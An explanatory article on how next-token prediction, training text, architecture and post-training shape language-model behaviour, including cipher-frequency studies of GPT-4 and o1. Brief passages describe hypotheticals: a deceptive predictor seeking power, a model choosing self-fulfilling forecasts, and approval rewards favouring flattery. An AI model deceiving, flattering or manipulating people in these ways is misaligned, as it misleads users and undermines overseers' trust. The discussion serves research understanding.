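# How next-token prediction shapes the behaviour and effects of large language models

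## How next-token prediction trains a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Developers set the network's huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, mainly through next-token prediction. They have the network assign probabilities to the next token in existing text, then adjust the parameters so that the token that actually followed would get a higher probability next time. They repeat this trillions of times. A network with only this training is called a base model, and everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant is called post-training.

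Researchers have traced many behaviours of language models to next-token prediction, including their fluency, their confident false statements, their weakness on rare tasks, and the sameness of their prose. But a model's behaviour could also come from its training text, the design of its network, or post-training. Telling these causes apart requires knowing exactly what next-token prediction involves.

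### Guessing the next piece of text

The mathematician Claude Shannon tested how well people predict text decades before large language models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, revealing the right letter after each miss. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly (69 percent) and missed mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. Context made the guesses much more accurate. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18 percent of the time; with 100 preceding letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 percent of the time.

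Shannon also noticed that the record of hits and misses, with the missed letters filled in, contains the same information as the passage, because an exact twin of the guesser could rebuild the text from it. Good prediction is therefore a form of compression. Shannon used guesses like these to estimate that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and independent of each other.

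Training a language model repeats this game with two changes. The model predicts tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), which a program cuts from the text using a fixed vocabulary. It also assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary instead of naming one guess. Instella-MoE, an open model whose developers documented every stage of its training, has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). At each position, a language model computes one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

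It may seem odd that predicting single tokens could capture anything about whole sentences or documents. The chain rule of probability explains why it can:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The probability of a whole sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This identity, called the chain rule, is exact. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that modelling whole sequences directly is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with length, while the chain rule reduces the problem to a series of ordinary classification problems. Next-token prediction is therefore one way to do density estimation, the general task of fitting a probability distribution to data.

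### The loss

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the predictions went. That number is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually occurred:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ)

Say a network reads a three-token text and gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their mean is about 0.77. The unit is the nat, which is what a bit becomes when the logarithm is natural instead of base 2. Raising *e* to the power of the mean loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15: on average the network was as uncertain as if it had faced 2.15 equally likely options. (The chain rule gives the same answer by another route. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, and the cube root of 1/0.1 is 2.15.)

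A network that spread its probability evenly over Instella-MoE's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8 nats. Liu and colleagues report a training loss of roughly 1.7 nats, a perplexity of about 5.5, at the end of pretraining, the long first stage that uses ordinary text. These figures depend on the tokenizer and on the text, so they can't be compared across models unless both match.

Developers also compute the loss on held-out text, which is kept out of training, because a network could score well on familiar passages by memorizing them. OpenAI recently published this loss on held-out code for its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the results as evidence that prediction is still improving. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the loss as a measure of how well a base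 model compresses the information in text, the same link between prediction and compression that Shannon illustrated with his example of an identical twin.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of text. For a chunk of five tokens, the network receives the first four as input and the last four are the targets, so the target at each position is the next token. A mask inside the network prevents each position from using later tokens. The network computes all its predictions at once, and the loss measures how poorly they match the targets. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and an optimizer moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

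If the true token had a probability of 0.25, the training step pushes its score up with a strength of 0.75, which is 1 minus that probability. It pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, but the calculation contains no term for whether a sentence is true or useful. Each training step for Instella-MoE used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or almost 17 million predictions. At that rate, the 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining take about 423,000 steps.

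In some recent models, next-token prediction is the main term of the loss but not the only one. Liu and colleagues added a module that predicts one additional future token at each position, and gave its loss a weight of 0.3, later 0.1. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar method with two extra prediction modules, used to train the much larger open model of the same name.

### What the loss pulls towards

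Many passages have more than one reasonable continuation, so no network can bring the loss to zero. What is the best it can do? Suppose that after a certain phrase the text continues with token A 70 percent of the time and with token B 30 percent of the time. A network that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. Hedging at 0.5 each costs 0.69, and overconfidence, at 0.9 and 0.1, costs 0.76. In general, if p is the true distribution of next tokens in a given context and q is the network's, then

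average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, and D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions. D is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the true conditional distribution, even though each training example shows just one outcome.

An early experiment displays this nicely. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. The code for each word was unrelated to the code for every other, so the input carried no hint of which words were nouns. Judged against the words that actually came next, the trained network looked poor: its error was 0.88, when a network that output nothing but zeros would have scored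 1.0. Judged against the frequencies with which each word could follow, its error was 0.053. It had picked up the probabilities from single outcomes. (Elman's error measure was squared error, not cross-entropy, but squared error also bottoms out at the true probabilities.)

When Elman averaged the network's internal activity for each word, the words grouped into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with no instruction to sort them. However, Elman passes on Tony Plate's warning that averaging over contexts can itself introduce a statistical artifact.

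The mathematical result has two limits. First, the ideal predictions match the distribution of the training text, including its errors. If 30 percent of the passages that open in a certain way continue with a falsehood, the ideal prediction gives that falsehood a probability of 30 percent. Second, the result doesn't guarantee that training will reach the lowest possible loss. Almost any long passage is unique, so a network has to generalize from similar contexts, and the mathematics of the loss doesn't determine which contexts it will treat as similar.

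### Training and writing are different procedures

During training, the network makes every prediction from the true preceding text. Even if it gave the right word a probability of only 0.01, it makes the next prediction from text that includes that word. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the network process thousands of positions in parallel. Sun and colleagues credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989).

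When the model writes, there is no true text to supply each next token, as there was in training. The system uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, either the most likely one or a random draw, appends it to the text, and feeds the result back into the model to get the next token. This process, called autoregressive generation, must produce tokens one at a time, and an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. Some researchers blame this difference from training for failures on tasks that need planning.

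### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, as on an exam paper. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers switch the training text to prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, notes that this stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

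Preference training changes the objective. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the older method, in which developers train a second network to predict which of several responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model to make responses with high predicted scores more probable, within limits that keep it from losing its command of language. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second network and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

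Outcome-based reinforcement learning differs most from next-token prediction because it does not use existing text to determine the correct next token. The model writes complete attempts at a task, a checker determines whether each one succeeded (for example, whether the number is correct or the program passes its tests), and training makes successful attempts more probable.

Instella-MoE's pretraining used far more data than its later stages. After 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, the model trained on roughly 300 billion more, chosen to strengthen mathematics, science and code and to accustom it to long documents. Post-training then used about 2.9 million example answers, 150,000 preference pairs and 29,800 prompts for reinforcement learning. Each preference pair contained an answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and no human ranked them. In the last stage, on-policy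 distillation, the model wrote its own text and specialized "teacher" models scored it token by token. Nemotron 3 Ultra went through broadly the same stages, with 20 trillion tokens of pretraining and more than ten teachers.

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, but it doesn't always use less computation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger pretraining, which dominated from 2018 to 2023, to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training one coding model took more computation than pretraining its base model.

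Pretraining has also become more like the later stages of training. In the data mixtures that NVIDIA published, synthetic text in the style of example answers makes up about 15 percent of the first phase of pretraining and 17 percent of the second. A base model of 2026 has therefore been trained on many answers to questions before anyone starts turning it into an assistant.

### Four possible causes of a behaviour

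A trait in a language model, such as inventing sources when asked about obscure topics, could come from the training objective, the training text, the network design, or post-training. The clean way to find the cause is to compare two models that differ in only one of these.

Isolating the effect of the objective means training the same network on the same text with a different loss. This is expensive because it can take a full training run. The loss is also rarely the only difference, since a loss that covers tokens beyond the next one may need an extra module, which changes the network.

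Training text is easier to isolate, because developers can branch off from a half-finished model. NVIDIA took a smaller model partway through pretraining, trained it on 100 billion more tokens, and found that including a collection of legal datasets raised its average on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. The loss was the same and the text made the difference. (How much law the model learned is less clear, since many of the added datasets consist of questions in test format, and one has LegalBench in its name.)

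Comparisons of network design hold the text and the loss fixed. Liu and colleagues rewired the connections between Instella-MoE's layers to speed up training and kept all settings and random seeds the same. The change hardly affected ability, with an average score of 50.38 against 50.33. Other design choices clearly change how a model works internally. Many models contain a few internal values that are vastly larger than the rest, and certain tokens that draw a large share of the network's attention whatever they mean. The two usually occur together, but this is largely a side effect of the design, and good prediction doesn't require both. When Sun and colleagues changed how the network rescales its internal values, the giant values disappeared while the attention pattern stayed, and prediction did not get worse.

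The effects of post-training can be studied by comparing a base model with the models trained from it. Fully open projects allow this comparison when they release the model after every stage, as Liu and colleagues did. *Olmo 3* (2025) also includes reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, which helps to separate its effects from those of training on example answers. For closed models, outsiders have only rougher evidence. Pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so if two models have equal pretraining loss but unequal ability, the difference probably comes from later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

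Even good comparisons won't always identify a single cause. Next-token prediction trains a network to match its training text, so the objective's effects depend on that text. If a trait appears after next-token training on web pages but not after next-token training on textbooks, it comes from the combination of objective and text, and next-token prediction alone is at best a partial explanation.

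## The argument that the training task explains behaviour

People who explain a model's behaviour by next-token prediction usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. Training keeps the parameter values that make text easier to predict.
2. A network with this history carries traces of it into tasks that have nothing to do with prediction.
3. The traces survive post-training.
4. Anyone who knows the training task can therefore foresee some of the model's strengths and failures.

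The claim that training favours good prediction just describes the training procedure. The forecast depends on whether learning to predict text affects how a model performs other tasks, and on whether post-training removes those effects. Both are empirical questions.

### Explaining a system by its task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the most developed version of this argument in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They propose starting from the problem a system developed to solve and working out where such a system ought to struggle. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. Researchers often give language models tests designed for people, such as school exams, and they worry that these tests mostly reveal abilities that people and models share, and miss weaknesses that only models have.

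The idea has roots in cognitive science. David Marr, who studied vision, held that researchers should work out what problem a visual system solves, and why, before they ask which algorithm or which neurons solve it. The psychologist John Anderson described that problem in terms of the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues the goal, and the limits on its computation. For a language model, McCoy and colleagues translate these into the training task, the training text and the network design, and leave post-training for later work. Their explanation therefore depends on more than the objective. They also point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably do better with common word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better with common tasks. A successful forecast would therefore not show that predicting the *next* token was responsible.

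McCoy and colleagues compare language models to the human back. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, with the spine parallel to the ground. Humans stand upright, which strains the spine and makes lower back pain common. This ancestry explains a problem that would be puzzling if one looked only at how people use their backs now. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues expected training on next-word prediction to make models better at reversing a list when the result is an ordinary sentence, even though a person who knows the rule should be able to reverse any list. Their tests of five models mostly supported this.

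The same reasoning also explains the models' strengths. Internet text contains passages that begin "In summary" and lines such as "17 + 34 =", so learning to continue them trains a network in summarizing and arithmetic.

The argument is only that some tasks are *harder* for language models than others, not that models can't do them, and any setting in which the difference appears counts as support. This lenient standard means that a better model wouldn't refute the theory just by doing the harder tasks well, but also that the theory could be right and matter little in everyday use.

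The weakest step in the argument is the claim that traces of next-word prediction survive later training. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that prediction shapes a model more than later tuning does because it takes up much more of the training. They wrote this about models from 2023 and 2024. Cursor has since used more computation to post-train a model than was used to pretrain its base, so the length of the prediction stage is no longer enough to show that it has more influence. The comparison with the back doesn't show this either, because evolution had to modify the inherited spine in small steps, while post-training may be able to change a network more thoroughly.

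### The octopus and the parrot

Some critics draw a much stronger conclusion from the training task: that a text predictor can only recombine patterns of words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which concerns things outside language. A model trained on text gets only the forms, so in their view it cannot learn the relation, no matter how much text it reads.

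They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and after listening for long enough it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what ropes and coconuts are, so it falls back on a phrase that B used in similarly worded exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!", and A, who assumes that there is a person at the other end, reads it as a sensible reply. Finally a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send. (Bender and Koller tried the bear question on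 GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!")

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the widely used term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It describes a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without any reference to meaning.

The octopus story supports two separate claims. The first follows from a definition. If meaning is a link between language and something outside it, then the octopus, which has never had access to anything outside language, has not learned meaning, and no test of its replies could show otherwise. The second claim is that the octopus will eventually fail to reply convincingly. Bender and Koller argue that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a system can also compute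 its responses from a limited set of rules, as a calculator does when it adds two numbers whose sum was never stored in it. We can't tell which of these a network does just from the fact that it was trained on text.

Bender and Koller's other example shows how much depends on what the text contains. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and must then execute a program. They think it would fail, because code alone doesn't include information on how to run it. But they concede that real code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. They say a model could conceivably learn from these tests if its developer equipped it to identify and interpret them. This condition looks too strict, because the expected result in a test is also a token to predict. If a test states that add(2, 3) should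 equal 5, a network that could work out the sum would predict the 5 better, so the ordinary loss already favours learning what the function does.

They also exempt systems that learn from more than form, for example from text paired with photographs, and many systems now do. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes telling Claude that a modified video game had crashed. Claude found the screenshot of the error on Piper's computer, read it, and fixed the fault. Claude did much more than reply "Cool idea, great job!", but it had learned from more than bare text. The case therefore doesn't refute Bender and Koller, though it does show that their conclusion can't simply be applied to today's assistants.

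### Predicting text by modelling its source

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, starts from the same training task but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right meets 8,633 first and must factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened in the laboratory, whereas a model would have to predict it. Even human mistakes make the task harder, because predicting a particular person's mistakes requires knowing a good deal about that person.

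Yudkowsky credits OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever with the short version of the idea: text is a shadow of the processes that caused it, and learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever disputed the view that next-token prediction can at best match human performance. He argued that if the network is smart enough, a user could ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do.

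This works as an argument against a ceiling at human ability. The loss on the list of primes would keep falling as a model got better at factoring, well past the point where any human could keep up. But it doesn't follow that training will produce a model that can factor. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't manage it for large primes, and failing at it adds very little to a network's loss, since such lists are a tiny part of the training text. The network can spread its probability over plausible numbers and get better at predicting more common text instead. Commenters on the essay made the related complaint that its title is about what GPT models *are*, while its arguments are about the task they train on.

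Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, defend a more moderate version. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor needs some model of the world as well as of the author. But more detail brings diminishing returns, so they expect a network to model the writer's immediate situation fairly closely and distant events only roughly.

### From the task to the mechanism

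According to the parrot argument, a model's mechanism must be simple because its training task is simple. Yudkowsky and Sutskever reason from what a perfect predictor would need to what a real one contains. Neither conclusion follows directly, because two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one matches fragments of remembered passages and the other infers who is writing and why. The two networks may behave differently on unfamiliar text, so researchers need behavioural tests and studies of model internals.

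Hubinger and colleagues list about nine things that a successful language model could be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of people, a model of the world that predicts observations, and a deceptive agent that predicts well in order to gain power. They discard the cruder options because they think these wouldn't scale to human-level performance. But they expect that researchers will have to look inside a model to learn how it turns its knowledge of the world into predictions.

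*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either. It says the parrot argument confuses the process that built a system with what the system does once built. This comparison with evolution is compatible with the earlier one about the back, because evolution can explain why backs hurt without explaining what anyone is thinking. Next-token prediction could similarly explain a pattern of errors without being a good description of how a model solves an equation.

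### Models that learn from their own attempts

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, objects that the models people use have been trained not only to predict text but also with outcome-based reinforcement learning. This makes a token more probable because the attempt containing it earned a high reward, rather than because it came next in an existing text. The model still produces one token at a time, but McGoldrick takes this to describe only how it generates text.

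McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One uses a database of grandmaster games to play the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The other, an idealized engine, has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. Both output a next move, but it would be strange to call the engine a next-move predictor, since it isn't designed to match anyone's games.

The objection is right about the training objective, but the chess comparison leaves out the order of training. The engine did not learn from grandmasters' games, whereas a language model is already a fully trained text predictor when reinforcement learning begins (McGoldrick agrees that base models behave as next-token predictors). A closer parallel would be a program that first learned from grandmasters' games and then improved by playing.

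This starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model makes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and training allows it 64 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 6 percent, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in ten tries, at least one success in 64 is almost certain. Pretraining largely determines how often the model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins.

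A common form of reinforcement learning also holds the model near its starting point by penalizing it for drifting away. Hubinger and colleagues draw on a result by Korbak and colleagues, who showed that training with such a penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior. At the optimum,

new probability of an output ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the base model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.001, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.2, the probability rises to about 13 percent. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 96 percent. So the base model's preferences can persist or nearly vanish, depending on how hard developers push. An output to which the base model gave no probability at all stays at zero in either case.

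Piper makes an objection similar to McGoldrick's but goes further, crediting almost all of the intelligent behaviour of AI systems to the work done after pretraining. Piper's evidence is a base version of GPT-2, which continued the words "who was the president in 1880" with invented history. But GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than Claude, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training. One reader of The Argument replied that almost all the information in a model is already in its base, which may well be true but wouldn't show how much of the base model's behaviour remains after post-training.

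### Indifference to effects

Rewards also change whether a model's effects on the world influence its training. In pretraining these effects have no influence, because the text is already written and nobody acts on a prediction before the loss is computed. A prediction that would cause a panic if people read it gets the same score as an equally accurate one that nobody would notice.

The same holds within a single passage. Under teacher forcing, the network always continues from the true text, so it can't make its later predictions easier by favouring an early token that would be followed by more predictable text. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of objective myopic because it gives no direct incentive to optimize for anything long-term.

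However, Hubinger and colleagues argue that how a model will behave once people act on its predictions depends on how it generalizes from training. A model's predictions never influenced its training text, so training never rewarded it for taking their influence into account. Training never penalized this either, because it contained no cases in which a prediction could have changed the outcome. They give the example of a model that learned from past stock prices and now forecasts next year's. If investors trade on the forecast, a predicted fall can cause a sell-off that makes the prediction true. A model that took this into account could pick whichever forecast was most likely to fulfil itself, whether or not anyone wanted the result.

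Training that does not score text by its effect on readers can still produce a model that writes harmful text. People write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a model that predicts their writing well can produce text that does the same, in the voice of whatever character fits the passage.

Unlike next-token prediction, outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model according to what its output leads to. If the whole attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of its early tokens as well as its late ones. A model can therefore learn to take a step now because it helps later. Hubinger and colleagues observe that rewarding predictions for bringing about desirable outcomes would effectively mean building an agent rather than using a predictor.

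The source of the reward determines which effects of a model's output training optimizes. If a program checks the answer to a sum, the model is rewarded only for giving the correct number. If the reward comes from a person's approval, training also optimizes the output's effect on that person, and flattery can earn as much reward as accuracy.

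## Tests of whether common text is easier for models

McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. Their main example was the shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a set number of places along the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, moves each letter 13 places and turns "stay" into "fgnl". The rule works the same way for ordinary sentences and for nonsense, so a model that simply followed it would do equally well on both.

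### Why a common answer has an advantage

The forecast comes from Bayes' rule. For a given input,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable the input would be if the output were the right answer. The second is the prior, which is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. With a cipher, the likelihood is 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other message, so the prior should make no difference. But a neural network learns the cipher from examples and rarely gets it exactly right. It therefore gives several messages a likelihood above zero, and the prior affects which one it outputs.

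Suppose the correct message is "their names were chanted". The phrase "their names were changed" is much more common, and in rot-13 the two differ by a single letter. To use invented numbers, a model might give the correct message a likelihood of 0.9 and the common one 0.05, while the common one is 100 times more probable as text. The weights are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the wrong message gets about 85 percent of the probability, even though the model reads the cipher fairly well. For the correct message to be the more probable one, the likelihood of the common one would have to drop below 0.009.

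A network doesn't have to compute these two factors separately. But when it can't determine which of two continuations is right, giving the more common one a higher probability lowers its average loss, so next-token training favours this.

The same reasoning led McCoy and colleagues to two further predictions. First, a model should make more errors on tasks that are rare in its training text, because it has had few examples to learn from and its likelihoods will be less accurate. Second, rare inputs should matter less than rare tasks. Networks usually handle new examples of a familiar task well, so an unusual input should cause trouble mainly when the task requires having seen that particular input before.

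### The original tests

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, counting, sorting and multiplication. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3. For the tasks that used sentences, the researchers prepared sets at three levels of probability. The common sentences came from a news service. For the middle set, they used another language model to replace some words with less likely ones that still fitted the grammar. For the rare set, they shuffled the words of the middle set. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Most conditions had 100 examples, and the statistical tests accounted for differences in length.

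GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a common sentence, and 13 percent when it was a rare one. Its accuracy was also lower for rare answers than for common ones on two other tasks, falling from 97 to 53 percent when it reversed a list of words and from 83 to 2 percent when it swapped each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The probability of the output had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those two, Gemini 1.0 got no answers right.

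Shuffled sentences are an extreme test because they are ungrammatical as well as improbable, so McCoy and colleagues also changed a single word in common sentences while keeping the grammar intact. In the example about names, which comes from this test, the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On these items, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more common sentence more often than the correct one.

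The errors also changed as expected when a model could barely decode the message. If all likelihoods are about equal, the prior determines the output, which should be something very common. GPT-4 could barely decode the rot-10 cipher, and it answered one rot-10 message with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The real message was about a university professor who had founded a newspaper.

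Rare inputs had little or no effect on accuracy in most tasks, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, its accuracy was 21 percent for common sentences and 11 percent for rare ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The exception was a task that asked for public figures' birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday from a name and can only learn it from the training text, and all five models did much worse with less common names.

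### Rare versions of common tasks

McCoy and colleagues counted examples in large collections of web text to find out which tasks are rare. Rot-13 is more than 100 times as common as rot-12, because people on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3 percent for every other shift. Claude 3 managed some of the rare shifts, but it also did best at 13.

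Rot-13 has an advantage over rot-12 besides being more common, though McCoy and colleagues treat rot-12 as no more complex. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or back gives the same letter, and a model can't go wrong by mixing up the direction. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, later found that GPT-4 does sometimes mix up the direction. Part of the gap between rot-13 and rot-12 may therefore have nothing to do with frequency.

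Pig Latin allows a cleaner comparison because its versions treat most words identically. Speakers move the first consonants of a word to the end and add "-ay", but they disagree about words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the first version in one large text collection, 46 of the second, 26 of the third and 8 of the fourth. GPT-4 translated 42 percent of sentences correctly into the most common version and 23 percent into a rare one. Models also did better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text, and better at making acronyms from first letters than from second letters.

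Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with different tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 tasks that models did well and changed one of the usual assumptions in each. In one, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. GPT-4 got every sum right in base 10 but only 23 percent in base 9. It got 82 percent right in base 8, which is further from base 10 but more common in text than base 9, so frequency seems to have mattered more than similarity. In another task, models worked out what a program would print in an invented language identical to Python, except that it numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74 to 25 percent, even when the prompt told it to think step by step.

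A model might fail such a test because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to check for this. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90 percent of the time. The altered tasks might also be harder in themselves, which is more difficult to rule out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

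Worked examples narrowed the gap between base 9 and base 10. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but contained no examples, GPT-4 got 39 percent of the base-9 sums right. With 16 worked examples, it got 88 percent, still 12 percentage points below its base-10 score. Sixteen examples could hardly have taught a model to add, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the ability it needed but not used it reliably on an unfamiliar version of the task.

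### Reasoning before answering

All the results from McCoy and colleagues so far come from models that answered directly. Writing out intermediate steps might remove the effect, since each step has an obvious answer. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write out the whole word. Some strings were words, such as "mariner" and "shrines", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". All were two tokens long, so differences in how the model splits up text couldn't explain the results.

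Writing out the steps helped a lot, but GPT-4 still did better on common words in rot-13, decoding 70 percent of them and only 26 percent of the nonsense strings. Part of the reason can be seen in its written steps. A model can correctly decode the letters S, T, A and Z and then answer STAY. In a cipher with a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter of a nonsense string correctly in 21 cases, but gave the wrong final answer in 14 of them. With common words, it made this error in 7 of 26 cases.

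The same tendency also corrected mistakes. When GPT-4 had got at least one letter of a common word wrong, it still gave the right final answer in 34 of 74 cases, compared with 1 of 79 for nonsense strings. This works roughly like a spellchecker. It helps when the intended text is ordinary, but does harm when the text is unusual and its exact wording matters.

Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a version of the cipher task that used the same procedure with numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly, so its trouble with ciphers was not a general inability to follow the steps.

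OpenAI's o1 was a stronger test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the original tests on an early version, o1-preview. O1-preview did much better than the older models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

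The effect of rare tasks shrank more. On the original items, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones, but many of its scores were so high that there was little room for a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the messages were improbable, it again did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13.

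They also counted the tokens that o1-preview used while reasoning, which can reveal differences in difficulty that accuracy doesn't. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. On three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, however, the token counts were almost the same.

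### Where the effect stands now

The study of o1-preview appears to be the latest direct repeat of these tests, and newer work bears on the question less directly. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models, including o1, three examples of an unnamed cipher and a new message to decode. The models often replaced a word with a synonym, which suggests that they had decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. Li and colleagues then added noise to the 40 most predictable messages. The accuracy of Claude 3.5, the best model overall, fell from 59 to 25 percent, and that of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24 to 6 percent. This fits the theory, although noise could also make a message harder to decode in other ways.

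*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the same kind of error. GPT-4o had to decode the made-up string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o explained the method and decoded the second word correctly, but it decoded the first as "ranker", an English word.

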